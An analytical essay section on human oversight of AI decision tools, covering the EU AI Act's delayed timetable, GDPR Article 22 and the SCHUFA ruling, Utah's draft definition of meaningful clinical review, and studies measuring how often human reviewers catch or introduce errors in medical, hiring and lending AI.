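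Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that competence is hard for a regulator to verify. An inspector can check that the hospital appointed and trained someone, but can learn little from these records about whether she would stop a wrong dose. He concludes that until late 2027, if anything ensures competence, it will be contracts that make the provider pay when the promised human fallback fails. He is right about the difficulty, but goes too far in arguing that a regulator can verify competence no better than a client can. An inspector with legal powers could ask for the logs, or watch how the overseer handles deliberately wrong doses.

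### The delayed timetable

Neither article applies yet. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. Under the amended Article 113, those duties now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The EU justified the delay by citing a lack of finished technical standards and of national authorities to enforce the rules.

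The duties for medical software may change again before they start. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product-safety law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and it can limit the Act's requirements there. It can limit Article 14, among other provisions, but not Article 26. The maker of a CT tool might therefore end up following the oversight rules in medical-device law, while the hospital would still have to assign competent people to oversee it.

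Some systems may never have to comply with the high-risk rules. The amended Article 111 applies them to a system already on the market at the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recital in the law's explanatory preamble adds that if one unit was on the market before that date, later units of the same design are exempt too. A company that lawfully sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 can therefore go on selling the same model in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

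Critics warned of this while the law was still being negotiated. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quoted Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, who called the provision "a loophole". He argued that it rewards companies for launching their riskiest systems early, because those systems carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that hiring software, for example, could stay outside the law indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicted that many high-risk systems would never have to comply.

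The objection is correct as a reading of the text, but how much it matters in practice depends on what counts as a significant design change. Developers of generative AI often replace their underlying models, which could well qualify. A bank's credit-scoring formula can run unchanged for years, so the gap is probably widest for the older predictive systems that already make decisions about loans and jobs. The exemption covers deployers as well as providers, so a bank using an exempt system would have no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent overseer, though data-protection law would still apply.

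### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a ban in principle, which protects people whether or not they invoke it.

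The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may make an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to offer an easy way around these requirements. A bank could have an employee confirm each automatic refusal and then argue that a person made the decision. The CJEU considered a version of this argument in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, where the person worked for a different company.

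In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and broadly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions. The data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

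The Wiesbaden court saw a problem with SCHUFA's position. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the lender makes the decision, SCHUFA does not owe OQ that information, and the lender cannot provide it because it doesn't know how the score is calculated. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be the automated decision.

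The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. Verfassungsblog (2023) breaks Article 22 into three conditions: a decision about an individual, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect. The dispute was over whether a score is a decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that a credit refusal was a significant enough effect. In deciding that question, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of lending practice, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, in which a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

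Under this reasoning, the decision happens when SCHUFA's computer produces the score, so an employee who handles the file later at the bank cannot make it any less automated. But MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court in Wiesbaden still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met the conditions for lawful automated decisions. The Wiesbaden court had already expressed serious doubts about whether the German law on scoring was a valid basis for one of the exceptions.

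"Draws strongly" is not a precise threshold. Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications with poor scores. One refuses 980. The other reads payslips and bank statements and refuses 600. The first looks much more like the lenders in the SCHUFA case, but the figures alone do not prove that its staff defer to the score. If the score is accurate, a careful loan officer might also refuse 980. She is deferring to the score unless she has other evidence in front of her and would lend when that evidence outweighs it. It is also uncertain how far the ruling extends beyond scores that one company sells to another, for example to a diagnosis that doctors in the same hospital almost always accept.

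### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that many mentions of a "human in the loop" are a form of public relations. They model their term on greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They object partly to the phrase itself. In a control loop, such as that of a remotely operated robot, information flows from the sensors to the controller and instructions flow back. But when a colleague offers to keep you in the loop, you expect to be informed and usually not to do anything. A clerk who only sees a system's decisions is "in the loop" in this everyday sense, but the phrase makes it sound as if she controls them.

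Their legal complaint is that a nominal human can shield a system from regulation. Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company that adds a person, however passive, can argue that the article no longer applies. The people affected might learn very little about what that person did. Wilson and colleagues see the same incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. The Commission dropped that proposal in February 2025.

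They also draw on Ben Green, who studied government rules on human oversight of algorithms and argued in 2022 that these rules let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm. If he is right, nominal oversight can be worse than none, because an agency might reject a flawed algorithm if it could not promise that somebody would check the results.

The SCHUFA ruling weakened the legal part of the criticism by making a passive employee at the lender a poor defence. The AI Act also leaves less room for the tactic, because its high-risk duties extend to systems that only assist a human decision. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, having a person who cannot overturn the output does not count in a company's favour. These rules are less effective when the person could overturn the output but never does. Wilson and colleagues show that companies have a reason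 to appoint such people, but do not measure how many do. They propose surveys and workplace observation to find out what people "in the loop" do, including how often they override the AI.

### Utah's definition of meaningful review

A draft law in Utah tries to word its definition so that it excludes people who review in name only. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* notes that the state's rules on medical practice assume a licensed human does the work, and that health-care providers cannot always tell which rules still fit once they use AI. On 24 November 2026, the Office and State Representative Dave Shallenberger published draft language for the 2027 legislative session. It has no bill number yet, and the Office describes it as "not set in stone".

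According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft divides clinical AI into three classes, depending on how far the software can go before a clinician steps in:

- Assistive systems write draft notes or propose diagnoses, but a licensed clinician must make an "affirmative decision" before any clinical action follows.
- Directive systems act first, following an approved written protocol, and the clinician's review comes afterwards.
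- Integrated autonomous systems make diagnoses, give treatment or write prescriptions with no meaningful review at all.

Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract between the company, the Office and the agency that regulates the activity. The agreement subjects the company to regular audits. A company that wants to avoid this process therefore has to show that a clinician actually reviews its system's output.

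Meaningful review, in the draft, means that a licensed clinician evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient and has the authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

- reading only a sample of the outputs
- reading an output once the patient already has it
- verifying nothing more than that the software ran or the paperwork is complete
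- releasing each output by default unless the clinician blocks it
- review by a clinician with "too many outputs, too little time, or too little information" for a proper judgment of each case

Utah requires the reviewer to be what Baum and Laux call a gate, while under Article 14 what they call a switch can be enough. Software that sends out prescription renewals after ten minutes unless a doctor objects might satisfy the European rule if the doctor was competent and could stop it, but in Utah it would need an agreement with the state.

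Some of the excluded practices are still worth doing. Auditing a sample of outputs, for example, is a good way to spot drift, but it doesn't protect the patients whose outputs nobody sampled.

The exclusion of overloaded reviewers is the most ambitious part of the definition, because it makes workload part of the legal test. Article 26 only implies this, through the word "support". But "too many" and "too little" are vague, and a hospital could find out only afterwards that its staffing fell short. Requiring individual review of everything also means that a clinic with very reliable software would have to pay someone to read each routine output or go through the sandbox, and neither may be worth the money for low-risk renewals.

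The draft would also require each hospital to record, for every AI tool, who may act on its output and when a clinician must review or overrule it. The state would enforce this through the hospital's licence. Hospitals could not make using a tool a condition of employment, which would give some protection to a clinician who does not trust it. Separate provisions deal with malpractice.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

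Sterz and colleagues offer a more general test in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to influence the system in ways that matter to her goals. Epistemic access, as Faas and colleagues explain, covers not only the risk but also the system's current state, the available interventions and their consequences. Self-control includes keeping her attention on the task, and fitting intentions include a willingness to make the effort needed to reduce a risk.

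Sterz and colleagues treat self-control as separate from the power to act and a grasp of the situation. It can look redundant because someone having a seizure loses all three, but an alert and composed person may still have no button to press and no idea what the system is doing. In many situations self-control comes first, because without it the overseer cannot use the power or knowledge she would otherwise have.

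The conditions also make it easier to see what the two laws leave out.

| Condition | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Utah draft |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Ability to override the output and stop the system; necessary authority | Authority to change or reject the output before it reaches the patient |
| Epistemic access | Understanding of the system's limits; correct interpretation; competence and training | A clinical licence; enough information to judge the output |
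| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias; necessary support | No credit for review with too many outputs or too little time |
| Fitting intentions | No express requirement | No express requirement |

Both laws cover power and knowledge fairly thoroughly and self-control indirectly, but neither expressly addresses intentions. That is understandable, because an inspector can't observe a reviewer's intentions. But employers influence motives through pay, targets and promotions, and a rule could address those. Faas and colleagues similarly argue that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions, but can make the work satisfying enough that more people want to do it well.

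According to Sterz and colleagues, how much power and knowledge an overseer needs depends on the context. The same conduct could therefore be effective oversight of appointment reminders but not of chemotherapy doses.

### Three hundred approvals a day

If a doctor approves 300 AI recommendations to adjust patients' blood-pressure medicine in an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 96 seconds for each. In this example, the software is classed as high-risk and the European duties already apply.

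The provider could easily comply with Article 14, which is more or less satisfied if the screen shows the patient's record and the basis for the recommendation, the manual describes the software's weak points, and the reject and stop buttons work. The article does not limit how many recommendations one person reviews. The clinic is less clearly in compliance, because 96 seconds might not amount to "necessary support". Its paperwork would still look fine, with a licensed doctor, a training certificate and written authority to overrule the software.

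Under the Utah draft, the answer depends on how difficult the cases are. Suppose that nine in ten take 30 seconds and the rest take ten minutes, because she has to look up kidney function or a recent hospital stay. The 270 simple cases take 135 minutes and the 30 hard ones take 300, for a total of seven and a quarter hours, which she could just manage. If two in ten are hard, the total is twelve hours and she has too many outputs to review meaningfully. Even the lighter load assumes that she can recognise a hard case within 30 seconds, and a recommendation that overlooks a patient's failing kidneys may look simple because it doesn't mention them.

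The draft would also not count three ways of getting through the list as meaningful review, even though her signature would appear on every recommendation she approved. She might approve all 300 with one click, without evaluating a specific output for a specific individual. She might open 30 and approve the rest without opening them, which checks only a sample. Or she might let the software send whatever remains at six o'clock, in which case those recommendations go ahead because nobody stopped them.

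A loan officer with the same workload might review refusals that a credit agency's score suggests. If she confirms 299 out of 300, a court could readily find that the bank draws strongly on the score, which would make the score itself the automated decision under the GDPR. Spending 96 seconds on each file would not change that unless she used the time to weigh other evidence.

Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the doctor formally has causal power, but it may be hard to use in practice. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a five-minute form, 20 rejections take 100 minutes that she does not have. Her epistemic access is adequate for the simple cases and doubtful for the hard ones. Her self-control will probably weaken during the day because, as Bainbridge points out, people struggle to keep watching a display on which little happens. Her intentions may be excellent, but a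 bonus for clearing the list by five o'clock would work against them.

If she never rejects a recommendation, an inspector can't easily tell from that record alone whether she is careless or the system is reliable. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, she sees about six bad ones a day, so a month of 20 working days without a rejection means she has let through about 120. If 0.02% are wrong, she sees a bad one about every 17 working days, and a month without a rejection would be unremarkable. The inspector needs an estimate of the error rate that does not come from the reviewer's approvals.

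## How many errors a human reviewer catches

A reviewer can lower a system's error rate by catching wrong outputs, but she can also raise it by changing correct ones. Whether her review makes the results more accurate depends on how often she does each and how often the system is wrong before she looks.

### The error rate after review

The calculation needs the system's error rate, p, and two figures for the reviewer. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs that she detects. The false-override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes or rejects.

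The outputs that are still wrong after review include the original errors she missed, which make up p(1 − c) of the total. They also include the correct outputs she spoiled, which make up (1 − p)f. The error rate after review is therefore

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

The formula assumes that the reviewer corrects every error she catches and that every needless override produces a wrong result. But a pharmacist who spots an overdose may replace it with a dose that is too low, and one who needlessly rejects a correct dose may only delay the medicine for an hour while she phones the prescriber.

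Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors, wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs, and checks 1,000 outputs from each of two systems.

| | System with 10% errors | System with 2% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors she misses | 40 | 8 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | 45 | 49 |
| Wrong after review | 85 | 57 |
| Error rate after review | 8.5% | 5.7% |

Her review slightly reduces the weaker system's errors but nearly triples the stronger system's. She is equally careful with both, but the stronger system has fewer errors for her to catch and more correct outputs for her to spoil. Review reduces the number of errors only if pc > (1 − p)f, or equivalently p > f/(c + f). For this reviewer, the threshold is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%.

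With the stronger system, the reviewer overrides 61 outputs in 1,000, and 49 of those overrides are mistakes. The number of disagreements implied by an agreement rate, such as the rates from Utah's prescription pilots, is therefore not the number of errors caught.

Review can be worthwhile even when it increases the number of errors, because some errors cost far more than others. In the earlier invented example, wrong dosage instructions did an average of $7,000 of harm each, since parents noticed 30% of them and the rest cost $10,000 each. For 1,000 instructions with a 2% error rate, the reviewer catches 12 errors and prevents $84,000 of harm. If a needless override costs $100 in delay and phone calls, her 49 needless overrides cost $4,900, and her checks cost another $5,000 at $5 each. Not counting the checks, review pays off here as long as a missed error costs at least about four times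 as much as a needless override.

That reasoning works when overriding the AI is the cautious choice. But a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning of bleeding on a CT scan makes a serious mistake herself, one no less harmful than failing to catch an error by the AI.

The cost argument also assumes that reviewers catch serious errors at least as often as trivial ones. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova's *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment that found the opposite. In the 2021 experiment, 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, used short personal profiles to predict how other people had done in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from other people, and some could adjust the advice. On average, the adjustments made the predictions less accurate. The students were less likely to adjust advice that was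 far off than advice that was nearly right, and they tended to make smaller changes to the advice that was far off.

A student with a short profile has almost nothing to check a prediction against, so a pharmacist with a reference book should be much better at noticing a tenfold overdose. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that reviewers miss only small errors.

Sele and Chugunova also found that students were more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its advice, a benefit that the formula leaves out. When they had to accept the advice as it was, 66% chose the model over an equally accurate person. The share was seven percentage points higher when they could adjust it. If a tool is better than the people who use it, letting them override it may improve results just by persuading more of them to use it.

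### A heart-sound AI that got steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice a failing AI system. The 48 participants classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the AI's help. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors.

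Each participant heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten, with equal numbers of normal and abnormal sounds. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it, but had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

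With the AI's help, participants classified 81.5% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58.3% in the last. The first figure counts against sign-off, because the AI alone was right 90% of the time, so review raised the error rate from 10% to 18.5%. By the formula, this result implies a false-override rate between about 10% of the AI's correct recommendations, if participants caught none of its errors, and about 21%, if they caught all of them. Even the lower figure is about twice the 5% in the worked example.

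In the last block, every AI recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught an error whenever they answered correctly. They caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the system was wrong about everything by the end.

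Half the participants had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own, a method psychologists call cognitive forcing. In the last block, this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had expected cognitive forcing to help, because someone who has already formed a view should be harder to sway.

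In the group that judged independently, first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but final answers were worse from the second block onward because participants abandoned correct first answers. Their confidence in their first answers also fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants, having heard that the AI was 96% accurate, doubted themselves rather than the AI.

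Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, by contrast, describes research in which clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment deferred to it more, especially when a language model had written an explanation. The type of advice may explain the difference, since a persuasive paragraph can shape how someone sees a case from the start, while the heart-sound AI only showed "normal" or "abnormal". The gap in the heart-sound experiment also comes from two groups of 24 people and ten recordings, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm, though better evidence that judging first does not reliably help.

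The experiment differed from practice in ways that could have made errors either harder or easier to catch. Participants had only a recording, which gives less information than a doctor gets from seeing the patient. But the system's accuracy fell from 90% to zero within 40 cases, which rarely happens in real systems and ought to be easier to notice than the slow drift that hospitals worry about. Doctors on a ward are also often tired or short of time, and the participants were not.

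### Clinicians who improved a knee-scan AI

Clinicians did much better in a crossover study from China. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals checked 200 MRI scans of the knee for damage to the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the joint. They read all 200 scans twice, at least 14 days apart, once with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without it, in random order. They had the patient's medical history both times.

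The clinicians were right 87.2% of the time by themselves and 96.4% with the AI. The researchers recorded whether the AI was right in each of the 8,000 assisted readings, so every term in the formula can be calculated.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readings | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| Clinicians right without the AI | 88% | 77% |
| Clinicians right with the AI | 99% | 67% |

The AI's error rate was 9.1%, and the clinicians corrected 67% of its errors. They overrode only 0.7% of its correct diagnoses. The formula gives a 3.6% error rate after review, which matches their measured accuracy. This result meets Gaube and colleagues' highest standard for oversight, synergy.

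The right-hand column also shows that, on the scans the AI got wrong, clinicians were right 77% of the time without it but only 67% with it. In 132 readings, a clinician who had made the correct diagnosis alone switched to the AI's wrong one. These cases accounted for 45.5% of the remaining mistakes. None of the clinicians the researchers interviewed afterwards believed the AI had misled them, and one said its mistakes were obvious.

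The low false-override rate accounts for most of the difference between this result and the heart-sound one. One likely reason for the low rate is that the screen displayed how accurate the AI had been at each level of confidence, so clinicians could see when to trust it. The researchers had also shown them examples of its mistakes beforehand. Clinicians were almost always right when the AI's confidence was very high, but over part of the middle range, where it was uncertain, they did worse with it than without it. Specialists improved only from 96.5% to 98.2%, while orthopaedic surgeons without sports-medicine training improved from 79% to 95.5%.

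### Bad advice from language models and mammogram software

A language model's output gives reviewers more to check than a label does, and its mistakes are often well written. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial on this problem, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers gave half of the physicians the model's normal recommendations and planted errors in the other half's recommendations for three of the six cases.

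Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The group with normal advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points overall and 18 points for the leading diagnosis alone. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, accuracy on those cases fell by about twice as much.

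The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial is good evidence that a short course does not fully protect doctors from bad advice. It is weaker evidence that the AI left them worse off. The comparison group received error-free advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap between the groups is the benefit of good advice. A later trial with a newer model, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, raised scores by 7.6 points by showing physicians how accurate each recommendation was likely to be.

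Some of the lowest catch rates are for mammograms. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

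Reviewers also add errors when they override correct suggestions. The very experienced radiologists agreed with 82% of the correct suggestions, so they overrode the other 18%. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, the formula gives them an error rate after review of about 29%, barely better than the 30% without review. For the inexperienced radiologists it gives 38%, so they would have made fewer errors by accepting every suggestion.

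An older study of mammograms found a somewhat higher catch rate. According to *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), Alberdi and colleagues found in 2004 that experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases, so they caught 52% to 67% of the errors. The 60% in the worked example is therefore a reasonable middle value for experts, but too high for beginners.

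How hard an output is to check seems to matter as much as the reviewer's experience. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. It also reports that showing the reasons for an output does not reliably help and can make people trust a wrong answer more. The catch rate on one task is therefore a poor guide to the catch rate on another.

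Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors in everyday work than in experiments. The experiments had planted errors in 30% of the later mammograms and in half of one group's written cases. A reviewer who sees one wrong output in fifty has less reason to stay alert. On the other hand, a doctor treating a real patient has more at stake than a volunteer and can order another test.

### Discrimination in hiring and lending

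Discriminatory advice is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because a single decision may look reasonable even if the pattern is unfair. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study led by Gaudeul and Arrigoni of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would resist such advice.

Researchers first paid 528 people in Italy and Germany to do sums and play a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train AI models that predicted who would work hard or repay. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used neither characteristic.

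The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A third had no AI, a third had a fair AI and a third had a generic AI. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had actually done. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no difference to how closely the professionals followed the AI. They were as likely to take advice from the generic AI as from the fair one. Without any AI, they had slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. Germans and Italians tended to prefer people of their own nationality, whatever the AI recommended.

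The professionals also ignored much of the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant far above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and as a group they earned no more with an AI than without one. They overrode useful predictions, but the discriminatory AI still shifted their choices toward its recommendations.

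In interviews with 13 of the participants, professionals said they saw their job as representing their employer, did not want to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

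People followed a biased AI more closely in a University of Washington experiment than in the European one. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Their choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations. The AI may have had more influence in this experiment because the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, which left participants with little besides its advice to tell them apart.

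The formula is also difficult to apply in hiring and lending because it requires people to agree on what counts as a wrong output. The generic models predicted performance with about 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for the fair ones. A recommendation to hire a man because he is a man might therefore count as correct by the measure that determined the professionals' pay, but as an error under discrimination law. A bank that audits its loan officers only on repayment would record a refusal to follow such advice as a false override.

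### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer's catch rate can also change over time. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using software that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors did not use it for every patient, so the study could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after the software was introduced. The share of these in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% within months.

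The study was observational, so a change in workload or in the mix of patients may explain some of the drop. It also measured how well doctors worked without the software, not how well they caught its mistakes. But both tasks require seeing growths that software hasn't pointed out, so a doctor who has become worse at working without the software is probably also worse at catching its mistakes.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes how software could weaken the skills of pathologists who examine bone marrow for signs of cancer. If the software handles the routine cells, pathologists see less of the full range of normal and abnormal ones, and may slowly lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. Gitau offers no measurements, but applies Bainbridge's irony of automation to a task where the remaining errors are subtle.

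A modest loss of skill could remove the benefit of review entirely. In the worked example, the reviewer reduced the error rate from 10% to 8.5%. If her catch rate fell from 60% to 45% and nothing else changed, the error rate after review would be back at 10%. Schlicker and colleagues point out that making doctors judge each case first might preserve their skills, even though it did not improve their accuracy in the experiment. It would also take longer, losing some of the time the software was supposed to save.

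### Whether people and AI beat the better of the two

The best-known study of this question, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and is now dated. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI tended to improve results when people were better alone, while adding a person tended to worsen them when the AI was better alone. The combination also did better on tasks that involved creating something than on tasks that involved choosing between options.

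The formula predicts this pattern if reviewers' habits stay roughly the same while systems improve. Reviewers who are better than the AI have many errors to catch and the skill to catch them, while those who are worse have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that they might wrongly change.

Most of those experiments came before language models were widely used in medicine. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of GPT-4 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to the model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Those with access apparently gained so little because they did not take enough of its advice or did not know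 how to ask for it.

Later trials have been more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a trial of GPT-4 in decisions about patient care found a modest improvement, and that benefits may be larger when doctors have had training or the software is part of a collaborative workflow. But these trials compared doctors using AI with doctors working alone, so they show that AI helps doctors, which few people now dispute, and not whether doctors improve on the AI.

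The heart-sound and knee-scan experiments both compared the human-AI combination with the better partner working alone, and their results were opposite. In the heart-sound experiment, the combination did worse than the better partner in all four blocks. That partner was the AI at first and the unassisted participants later. In the knee-scan study, the combination did better, even for non-specialists, who were less accurate than the AI when they worked alone. The non-specialists' success is an exception to Vaccaro's pattern. A less accurate partner can still improve the result if it makes mistakes on different cases and can tell when to rely on its own judgment, and the confidence display probably helped the non-specialists tell when to do that.

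Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible tests of successful oversight. One is whether a person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the other is whether they do no worse than people alone. The second test suits a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a new tool. The first is more relevant to a regulator deciding whether to require human sign-off, because the alternative is to let the AI's output take effect unreviewed.

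### Whether sign-off makes a strong system worse

Critics of mandatory review use evidence like this to argue that it can do harm. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises their argument that doctors often reject correct suggestions in favour of their first impressions and accept wrong ones that fit what they already believed. On this view, if an AI consistently outperforms doctors, a human reviewer "introduces noise rather than signal". Gaube and colleagues support oversight but also accept that it can introduce its own errors and bias.

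The threshold f/(c + f), shown in the last column, can be used to test the objection against the experiments. Review reduces the number of errors only if the system's own error rate is above this threshold.

| Reviewers | Catch rate (c) | False-override rate (f) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60% | 5% | 7.7% |
| Knee scans | 67% | 0.7% | 1% |
| Heart sounds (rough estimate) | 58% | 16% | 22% |
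| Mammograms, very experienced | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 20% | 20% | about 50% |

The heart-sound estimate is approximate because it combines the catch rate from the last block with the post-review error rate from the first block. It is consistent with the rest of the experiment, in which review made results worse when the AI's error rate was 10% and better when it was 40% or more.

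The objection is correct for several of these tasks. Few hospitals would buy software that misclassified more than a fifth of heart sounds, so any product good enough to sell would probably be more accurate without reviewers like these. The objection fails for the knee scans, because those clinicians would improve any system with an error rate above about 1%, including the one they had.

Some of the false overrides may be legitimate disagreements. Gitau notes that two experienced specialists can classify the same borderline bone-marrow cell differently without either being plainly wrong. The mammogram scale also leaves room for judgment. If researchers treat one expert's opinion as the correct answer, they count a radiologist who disagrees with it as making an error, and the table overstates how much harm she does. The heart-sound recordings had only two possible answers, but participants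 had to judge them without seeing a patient or a medical history.

The objection gets stronger as systems improve. If the knee-scan software were wrong only once in a thousand scans, review by even those clinicians would raise the error rate from 0.1% to about 0.7%. To avoid raising it, they would have to override fewer than about one in 1,500 correct diagnoses. They might come closer to that as they learned to trust the software, but they would probably also catch fewer of its errors. A reviewer who approves everything catches no errors and adds none, so the error rate is the same as it would be without review.

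The harm each error does also matters. For a drug dose, where a needless query means a phone call and a missed overdose can kill, review can be worthwhile well below the threshold. A regulator who relies on this argument should be able to say which errors do the most harm and show that reviewers catch them. The argument is much weaker for heart sounds or mammograms, where a mistaken override can itself be a missed disease.

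Supporters of sign-off can also argue that a reviewer protects against a sudden breakdown. In the worked example, on an ordinary day when the system has an error rate of 2%, the reviewer raises that rate by 3.7 percentage points. On a day when the system gets everything wrong, she lowers it by 60 points. If all errors are equally serious, the system would have to break down completely on more than roughly one day in 17 for her to prevent more errors than she adds. A hospital would stop using such a system if somebody noticed, but most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not.

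## Ways to organise review and other assurance practices

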